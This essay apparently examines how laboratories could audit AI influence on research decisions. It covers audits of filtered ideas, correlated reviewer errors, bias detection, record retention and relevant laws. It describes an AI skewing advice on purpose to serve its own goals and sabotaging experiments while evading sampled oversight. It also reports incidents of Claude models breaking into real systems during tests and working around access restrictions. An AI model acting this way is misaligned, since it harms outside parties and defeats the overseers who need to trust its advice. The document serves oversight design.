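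The same 30 failures do show that the filter was better than picking at random. If the discarded ideas had been as good as the ones it kept, of which one in five succeeded, the chance of 30 failures in a row would have been about 1 in 800. How large the audit needs to be therefore depends on whether the laboratory wants to check that the filter has some skill or that it discards few good ideas.

A single success would give an estimate of around 30 good ideas out of 900, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 155.

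These calculations optimistically assume that a good idea succeeds whenever someone tries it. In Epoch AI's experiment, Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the human method in training, tried to implement it but abandoned it after several negative results. An audit that relied on that attempt would have recorded a working method as a bad idea. If a good idea succeeds in only 60% of trials, then after 30 failures about 140 good ideas could remain, not 84. The team trying the ideas should also not know which ones the filter rejected, because they might put less effort into those.

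Trying hundreds of discarded ideas at once would be a lot of work, but a laboratory could spread it out. If it tried ten random rejects after each round of filtering, it would have tried 300 after 30 rounds, and it could combine the results provided the filter and the type of ideas had not changed much. The laboratory could also mix in some ideas already known from unpublished work to be good and check whether the filter keeps them. This would take less work, but these ideas might not resemble the good ideas the filter usually receives.

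The audit also covers only ideas that reached the filter. If an AI wrote the original list of 1,000, trying discarded ideas would not show what the AI had left off. To find those omissions, people would have to propose their own ideas before seeing the list, then check which ones were missing from it.

### Errors that planner and reviewer share

Laboratories could instead have a second AI review the first one's plans. This takes far fewer resources than trying discarded ideas, but it works best when the two models make different mistakes.

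Suppose an AI reviewer misses 20 of every 100 serious flaws. If a second reviewer also misses 20, and its misses are unrelated to the first one's, together they will miss about 4. But suppose no model from the first reviewer's developer recognises 15 of those 20 flaws, perhaps because the models learned from similar data. Then even ten models from that developer would together miss at least 15. Their unanimous approval would look like strong evidence but add little to the first review.

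An AI reviewer may miss more of a plan's mistakes when a related model wrote the plan. A planner tends to avoid mistakes it can recognise, so those that remain are more likely to be ones that related models also miss. To measure how well a reviewer checks a particular planner, a laboratory should therefore test it on that planner's own mistakes, as identified by people or by later results. Testing it on mistakes that people inserted could make the reviewer look better than it is.

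There is little direct evidence on how much this matters in research planning. *DesignTaste* (2026) cites work on a related bias, in which AI judges favour their own output. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an AI agent reviewed agent-written code, and in 94% of them the agent had written the code itself.

TasteVal is also somewhat exposed to this problem. An auditor built on Opus 5.5 checked every run for cheating, including Opus 5.5's own runs, and flagged none of that model's official submissions. People confirmed the cases that the auditor flagged, but they would not have seen a form of cheating that it failed to recognise. The result for Opus 5.5 may well be right, and an auditor from another developer could easily test it.

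Self-review has some value, as the harsh reviews in Kirgis and colleagues' study show. A different developer's model is likely to add more, although models from different companies can share training data and therefore some mistakes. A person who has not seen the AI's review would provide a more independent check, and could then compare their list of problems with the AI's.

### Small biases across many decisions

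An AI adviser can also be biased in a way that reviewing a single decision would not reveal. Suppose a laboratory's assistant often chooses between two equally promising experiments, one meant to make models more capable and the other to make them safer. An unbiased assistant would choose each type half the time. If the laboratory's assistant chooses the capability experiment 53% of the time, each choice will still look defensible because the two options were about equally good.

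An auditor would need about 2,200 such choices to have an 80% chance of detecting this bias. Over that many choices, the bias would move about 65 experiments from one type of research to the other. No team is likely to notice, especially if each sees only a few dozen of the choices. To detect the bias, the laboratory would have to record all the choices in the same format and analyse them together.

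An auditor could get an answer sooner by rerunning the AI's part of the decision, giving the assistant the same pair of proposals many times and changing only something that should not matter, such as their order or the name of the team behind each. Software can make thousands of these comparisons without involving staff. The auditor should decide beforehand which biases to test for, because at the usual 5% significance threshold, testing for 20 biases the assistant does not have would produce one false alarm on average.

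Such tests show that the assistant has a preference, but not whether the preference does harm. The laboratory might, for example, want the assistant to prefer cheaper experiments. To learn whether a preference is harmful, it would still have to run some of the experiments that the assistant tends to reject.

### Advice skewed on purpose

The errors discussed so far were accidental, but an AI might also skew its advice deliberately, because of goals it acquired in training or because someone instructed it to. Chan and colleagues include sabotaged experiments and manipulated test results among the incidents that companies should count. For each incident, the company would record what the AI attempted, the context, how people discovered it and how serious it was. The company would also assess whether the AI was pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. Chan and colleagues warn that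 the count could be far too low if AI systems try to avoid detection.

Advice can be skewed without containing a false statement, as it was in the farming trial, so fact-checking it would not be enough. Checks that depend least on the AI's explanations are more useful, such as trying rejected options and comparing the AI's advice with what experts preferred beforehand.

Random sampling can catch accidental errors, which may be spread across many decisions, but it can easily miss deliberate ones. An AI adviser could give good advice almost all the time and skew only the decisions that matter most to its goal. If it skews 1 decision in 1,000, a random sample of 30 has a 3% chance of including that one. A laboratory should therefore independently review every decision that is very expensive or irreversible, and randomly sample the rest.

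Chan and colleagues also propose controlled tests in which a company instructs an AI to subvert a copy of the company's research process, then measures how often its oversight catches the attempt. A low detection rate would be a clear warning, but a high rate would offer only limited reassurance because the tests cover only the kinds of subversion their designers thought to request. The tests also do not measure whether an AI would attempt subversion without instructions.

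## Who keeps the records, who may inspect them and what the law requires

To review a laboratory's irreversible decisions, or try the ideas its AI rejected, an outsider must first know what they were, and usually only the laboratory does. The laboratory chooses what to log, how long to keep it and who may see it. Most of the laws that limit those choices were written for other purposes.

### What laboratories say they log

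In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to have central records of all its critical AI development activities by 1 January 2027. It also wants AI to search those records for security threats and for concerning behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems. The company's August 2026 Risk Report, a periodic assessment of catastrophic risk from its models, includes the same goal. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary, quotes it as a plan to "comprehensively gather, centralize, and maintain logs for all critical AI development activities". Anthropic expects to have these logs in place by the time its AI can automate the work of large research teams, which it thinks plausible as soon as early 2027.

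The records are meant to help detect theft, sabotage and manipulated training. Whether they would include a ranked list of experiments depends on what Anthropic counts as critical. If an agent produced the list on the company's systems, a comprehensive log would probably contain it. The log would not show which experiments the lead researcher preferred beforehand, unless someone had asked them.

Anthropic has also begun signing all its internal token traffic, as part of a prototype that checks whether outputs came from a particular set of model weights. The signing has exposed one harmless fault. If the company extended the signing to stored logs, an auditor could confirm which model had produced a ranking.

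OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own use of its agents. Probes first read a model's internal activity, then a second model reviews the agents' behaviour, further automated layers investigate, and people respond to the findings. OpenAI tests the system partly on recorded incidents, which is one reason to keep old logs.

Some of this monitoring is recent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that existing tests had not captured. The company paused access and added monitoring of whole trajectories (an agent's full sequence of steps). By December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) listed monitoring during both training and internal deployment among the company's main methods.

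Automated monitoring generally focuses more on AI systems' actions than on their advice. This makes sense for preventing harm, because an agent that deletes files does damage at once, while advice has an effect only if someone follows it. But an auditor examining AI influence on plans, reviews and similar work will probably learn more from stored conversations than from monitoring alerts.

### What stored transcripts have revealed

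Several incidents at Anthropic in 2026 show how useful old transcripts can be. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into real companies' systems after a misconfiguration gave the models internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found three cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, staff assembling files for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, came across a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth case from January.

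The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that contained them. The search found the same four cases and no others of similar or worse severity. Nobody had known in January that these transcripts would matter, so the company might have lost them if it had kept only suspicious ones.

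Some influence becomes visible only across many decisions. For example, an assistant that ranks proposed experiments might slightly favor capability experiments. If the laboratory deletes each ranking once the team has acted on it, an auditor will never have enough rankings to detect the preference.

Keeping transcripts achieves little if nobody reads them. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, noted in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest of the three incidents disclosed in July had gone undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment as they happen. It also describes a further check of stored transcripts, which found other misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led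 to a break-in.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases. For example, Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic notified each one. An agency that receives a form may have no way to tell that an AI sent it, so such a warning depends on the laboratory's records.

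The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological-weapons filters did not run on chats in which contractors gave feedback for training its models. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the recording of flagged conversations, so none reached a reviewer. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

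The company still had the raw transcripts. It used Claude to screen every human message and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, of which 757 came from its own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the 378, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The evidence had therefore survived the loss of the record of flags, but for eleven months nobody knew there was anything to look for. Anthropic published a Risk Report in February without considering these platforms as a source of risk, and has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". It also now considers it more likely that other, similar problems exist. A laboratory that used one setting to control both an AI reviewer and the log of its comments could lose track of the reviewer's influence in the same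 way. Separate settings would help, as would an alert when a log that normally grows every day stops growing.

AI companies still decide partly for themselves how long to keep transcripts. Anthropic completed an internal report on data retention in March 2026 and says it has a major project under way to improve retention for certain future models. It decided not to set a public deadline, arguing that its internal processes would provide enough pressure.

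### METR's access to confidential evidence

Outsiders have seen some of what AI laboratories keep private. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) assessed that argument using unpublished material from the company.

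METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. Part of that evidence was a survey of how staff used the model, and METR objected to its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. Later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, persuaded it.

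METR's criticisms would apply equally to the proposed survey of AI's role in high-stakes decisions. If a company asks 20 people whether AI "changed" a decision and reports only the total, one misread answer moves the result by five percentage points. A reviewer who has the individual answers can correct the error. METR published its original review alongside a second that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers can see what the company changed in response.

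The review covered an argument that Anthropic had chosen to make. An auditor of upstream influence would need to choose which decisions to examine, since a company could otherwise present only those in which people were clearly in charge. Two recent changes could move reviews in that direction. Since April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers, according to the history of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026). The trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, did not request a review of the August report, according to The Next Web.

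Anthropic has also committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company and plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support such access. An evaluator present when a team chooses its next training run could ask what people preferred before they saw the AI's advice.

Outsiders without an agreement get much less access to records. Casar asked Anthropic in August for the logs of its cybersecurity incidents and complained in September that the company had not released them. He argued that without the logs, nobody outside the company could evaluate its claim that its normal safeguards would have prevented the incidents. He also asked who, if anyone, had been responsible for reviewing the network logs. Auditors could usefully ask this of any laboratory that claims to log everything.

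### Research on conversations that researchers never see

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a very different arrangement, in which METR and groups at Stanford and Oxford studied Claude conversations without reading any. Each group wrote a fixed set of questions, such as whether the assistant pushes back on the user. Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations per group. Software then tallied the answers or sorted them into clusters of similar ones, and dropped any cluster with too few conversations or accounts.

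The groups first tested their questions on a public collection of chats. Anthropic then ran the final versions on its own servers and checked every cluster before handing over the results. It withheld or redacted clusters covering between 3% and 4.3% of the conversations, depending on the group. It also removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that a badly phrased prompt had made them misleading. Under the agreements, Anthropic could review the findings only for user privacy, confidential information, information that could help people break its rules, and accuracy, and the groups could publish results that embarrassed the company.

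To test the privacy protections, Anthropic gave the results to specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks to try to identify users. They identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size in response.

The pilot used only consumer accounts, so it provides no evidence about influence inside a laboratory. Researchers could use a laboratory's own logs to study similar questions, such as how often an assistant offers options before the user has stated a preference. METR sampled coding sessions from just before and after the release of a new model, and the same design could show whether that rate rises when the laboratory's staff get a stronger model.

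Anthropic warns that if a question requires Claude to find a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however minor. Asking "How did the AI influence this decision?" would also produce an answer even when the AI had no influence. The question needs a "no sign of influence" option, and a person should check a sample of the answers.

Aggregate queries suit small, frequent choices better than large, rare ones. A laboratory might decide only four times a year whether to scale up a training run, and a minimum cluster size would remove all four decisions from the results. An auditor who wants to understand one expensive decision needs confidential access to its records.

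### What current laws require

Most AI laws require companies to assess and disclose risks but not to preserve the reasoning behind their research. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that several recent US state laws require companies to describe their safety practices publicly. The table shows the main duties in the European Union, California and New York.

| Law | Date | Does it cover plans, advice and drafts inside a laboratory? |
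|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: logs of high-risk systems | Originally 2 August 2026; postponed to 2 December 2027 for most such systems | Rarely, because choosing experiments is not a listed high-risk use |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Duties since 2 August 2025 and enforcement since 2 August 2026; models already on sale by August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 | Partly: companies must document the reasons for key design choices |
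| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Only as part of assessing catastrophic risk from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Much as in California |

#### The EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and other articles require companies to keep those logs for at least six months. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. An assistant that ranks experiments would not normally qualify. Even if it did, a company that kept its logs for only the required six months would have deleted Anthropic's January transcripts before August.

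The EU's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come closer to requiring a record of AI influence. Developers must document how they trained a model, including the "key design choices" and the rationale for them, and must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. Suppose an AI ranks five training recipes and the team adopts the top one. The company would have to explain why it used that recipe, but it could do so without mentioning the AI or the other four recipes.

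Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from a model's development, and a voluntary code of practice explains how. METR (2025) wrote an example of the safety framework the code calls for, in which a company identifies risks, analyses them and decides whether to accept them. Such a framework would cover AI influence on research only if the company had identified it as a source of risk.

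The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before the model goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. A laboratory could argue that an AI's plan for the next model is part of that development, and so falls outside the Act until the new model is released.

But the AI that wrote the plan may already be on the market, and its developer must then consider the risks from its use. The duty to assess risks from development would also have little effect if development were always exempt. According to the Act's preamble, the rules do not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product. A laboratory whose models are largely built by other models would have difficulty showing that this use is not essential to its product.

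Lawyers also disagree about whether a test counts as testing in real-world conditions when its agents reach real websites by mistake. The test has affected the outside world, but the company didn't intend it to. Even if regulators win both arguments, only the duties to assess risk will apply, and none of those requires a company to keep a rejected plan or record who read it.

#### California and New York

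SB 53 covers companies that train very large models, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines catastrophic risk to include risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. Anthropic (2026) recommends the same definition in its Advanced AI Framework, a proposal for policymakers. The definition includes use, so a company cannot ignore a model merely because it is unreleased.

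Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage such risks, including the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of internal use. A summary might mention that AI now plans many experiments, but the law doesn't require developers to submit the plans themselves. Developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish, as long as they keep the unredacted version for five years.

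The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. These include cases where a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. A developer might therefore have to report an assistant that deliberately skewed safety experiments to escape oversight, but would not have to report the one that persuaded a team to drop a control experiment.

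Under SB 53, a company faces penalties of up to $1 million each time it fails to follow its published framework, so it can add to its legal duties by putting more commitments in that framework. If a company promised there to record AI's role in every decision to scale up a training run, the state could enforce that promise. The same promise in a separate roadmap might have no legal force.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. The version the legislature first passed, in June 2025, also required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Such records would show how a company tested a model, but not how it chose what to build.

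### Older duties to keep working material

Other professions have long had to keep material that never appears in their final output. For company auditors in the United States, the most important rules followed the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor had shredded documents. Auditors of listed companies must now keep their working papers for seven years. The papers must be clear enough for an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit to see what the team did and found, and who did and reviewed the work.

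The rules also require the firm to keep evidence against the auditor's own conclusion, such as a memo on a significant matter that contradicts the final opinion. Auditors must document disagreements within the team about important conclusions and how they resolved them. After a short period for assembling the file, they may add to it but not delete anything, and each addition needs a date, a name and a reason.

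A similar rule would suit the choice of experiments. The laboratory would keep the AI's ranking, the lead researcher's note in favour of experiment E7 and the reason E9 replaced it. It would not have to keep everything, much as US regulators generally let auditors discard superseded drafts and notes that reflect only preliminary thinking. That exception would need to be narrower for AI research, where an early draft of a plan may be the only evidence that an option existed.

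Laboratories that test the safety of drugs and chemicals follow rules known as good laboratory practice. In the United States, a study needs a written protocol, and its director must sign, date and explain any change to it. Staff must record results as they get them. If they correct an entry, they must keep the original readable and give the reason for the change. The rules also cover worksheets and notes needed to reconstruct the study.

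Under such rules, the team that dropped its control experiment would have had to write down why. If the reason was the AI reviewer's comment, an inspector could have found that in the record years later. But the protocol describes a study that the laboratory has already decided to do, so the rules would not have preserved any record of the seven experiments that never ran.

Public-records laws can apply earlier in the process, to the questions an official asks an AI before making a decision. In 2025 the magazine New Scientist used the UK's Freedom of Information Act to obtain the ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. He had asked why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. In the United States, journalists obtained thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from the cities of Everett and Bellingham under Washington State's public-records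 law.

Courts have already addressed a similar question about work messages on personal devices. In *Nissen v. Pierce County* (2015), Washington's Supreme Court held that a prosecutor's work-related text messages were public records even though they were on a private phone. California's Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion about private accounts in *City of San Jose v. Superior Court* (2017). Neither case involved a chatbot, but both courts based their decisions on whether the message concerned public business, not on who owned the device. The same reasoning would cover an official who consults a chatbot at home about a pending decision.

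A government can require an organisation to keep records of its deliberations while restricting who reads them. US federal agencies, for example, can usually withhold pre-decision drafts and advice for up to 25 years so that officials can speak frankly. Private laboratories have no general duty to release their records to the public, and few people propose one.

### Objections to keeping and sharing records

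#### Staff privacy

Researchers put half-formed ideas, doubts about colleagues and personal worries into their conversations with AI. If managers can read everything, people may stop asking questions that make them look ignorant. The risk grows when an AI searches the logs for concerning behaviour. Under the EU AI Act, a system that evaluates employees' performance or conduct can itself count as high-risk.

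Aggregate reporting protects individuals less well in a laboratory than it did in the consumer pilot. Under Anthropic's privacy standard for that pilot, revealing something about a small, identifiable group counts as a harm. A laboratory may have only 30 people working on the data for its next model, so reporting that "a third of the data team adopted the AI's plan unchanged" would reveal a good deal about ten of them. Summaries over a whole year or several teams would protect individuals better, but they would also hide differences that an auditor wants to see.

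Sampling is more promising. Suppose a laboratory seals the records of the 400 expensive decisions it makes each year, and an outside auditor then picks 40 at random to inspect and never opens the rest. If ten records were falsified, the sample would have about a 66% chance of including at least one. Over two years with ten falsified records each, the chance would be about 88%. The few decisions with the largest consequences would still need a full review.

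#### Trade secrets

A list of rejected experiments could be very valuable to a competitor, perhaps more than the published result, because it shows which approaches a well-funded team considered and why it gave up on them. The consumer pilot could avoid this issue because its privacy standard also forbids linking a recognisable organisation to its unannounced plans, but auditors of a laboratory's research decisions have to examine such plans.

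Confidential access is therefore the more realistic option. For a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) removed commercially sensitive passages from the public version but showed them to METR, an outside organization, and asked for its view of the redactions. METR could then object if Anthropic had hidden something merely because it was embarrassing.

The August 2026 Risk Report shows why someone independent should check a company's redactions. Anthropic had an instance of Claude review the draft with access to internal documents and messages. The Next Web reports that Claude objected that the company had completely redacted one of the incidents most informative about the model's alignment, and said it could have published a more abstract account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report without that account. An independent person might have reached the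 same view and could have said so under their own name.

#### Legal exposure

Detailed records can become evidence against the organisation that kept them. In 2025 a US court hearing the New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, and later to hand over 20 million of them with identifying details removed. A company's lawyers might reasonably worry about a file showing that managers went ahead with a training run after an AI had warned against it.

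That worry is also a reason to record the decision, because the people harmed by the decision would want to know about the warning. But if keeping records is voluntary and only increases a company's liability, the companies with the most to hide will keep the fewest records. Older rules reduce this problem by requiring everyone they cover to keep records and by limiting some uses of them. US law protects material that auditors give to their regulator during an inspection from use in private lawsuits, but it does not protect the auditors' own copies. The Food and Drug Administration does not normally ask to see what a testing laboratory's internal quality inspectors found, because it wants them to report problems candidly. AI laboratories could receive similar protection for what they show an auditor, but no immunity for the underlying decision.

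#### Moving to unrecorded tools

Staff who dislike the log can ask a chatbot on their own phones instead. Rules alone do not prevent this, as ICML found when it banned some reviewers from using language models. A heavily monitored laboratory could end up with a log of trivial requests while the advice that matters goes unrecorded, and the log would then make AI seem less influential than it was.

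OpenAI's account of monitoring its agents includes a section on how to watch them without giving them an incentive to hide what they are doing. The equivalent for people would be to keep audit records out of performance reviews and to punish missing records more severely than bad questions. The approved tool should also be at least as good as the alternatives. Researchers have little reason to use a weaker public model if they can use the laboratory's own and nobody will hold a foolish question against them.

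The Washington court's solution for private phones would work here too. The court told the prosecutor to search his own phone, hand over the messages about his work and swear that he had done so in good faith, rather than letting the county search it. Before an expensive training run, a laboratory could ask each decision-maker to sign a statement listing any outside AI advice they had used. Some would forget and a few would lie, but it is easier to investigate undisclosed advice later if people were asked about it and signed their answers.
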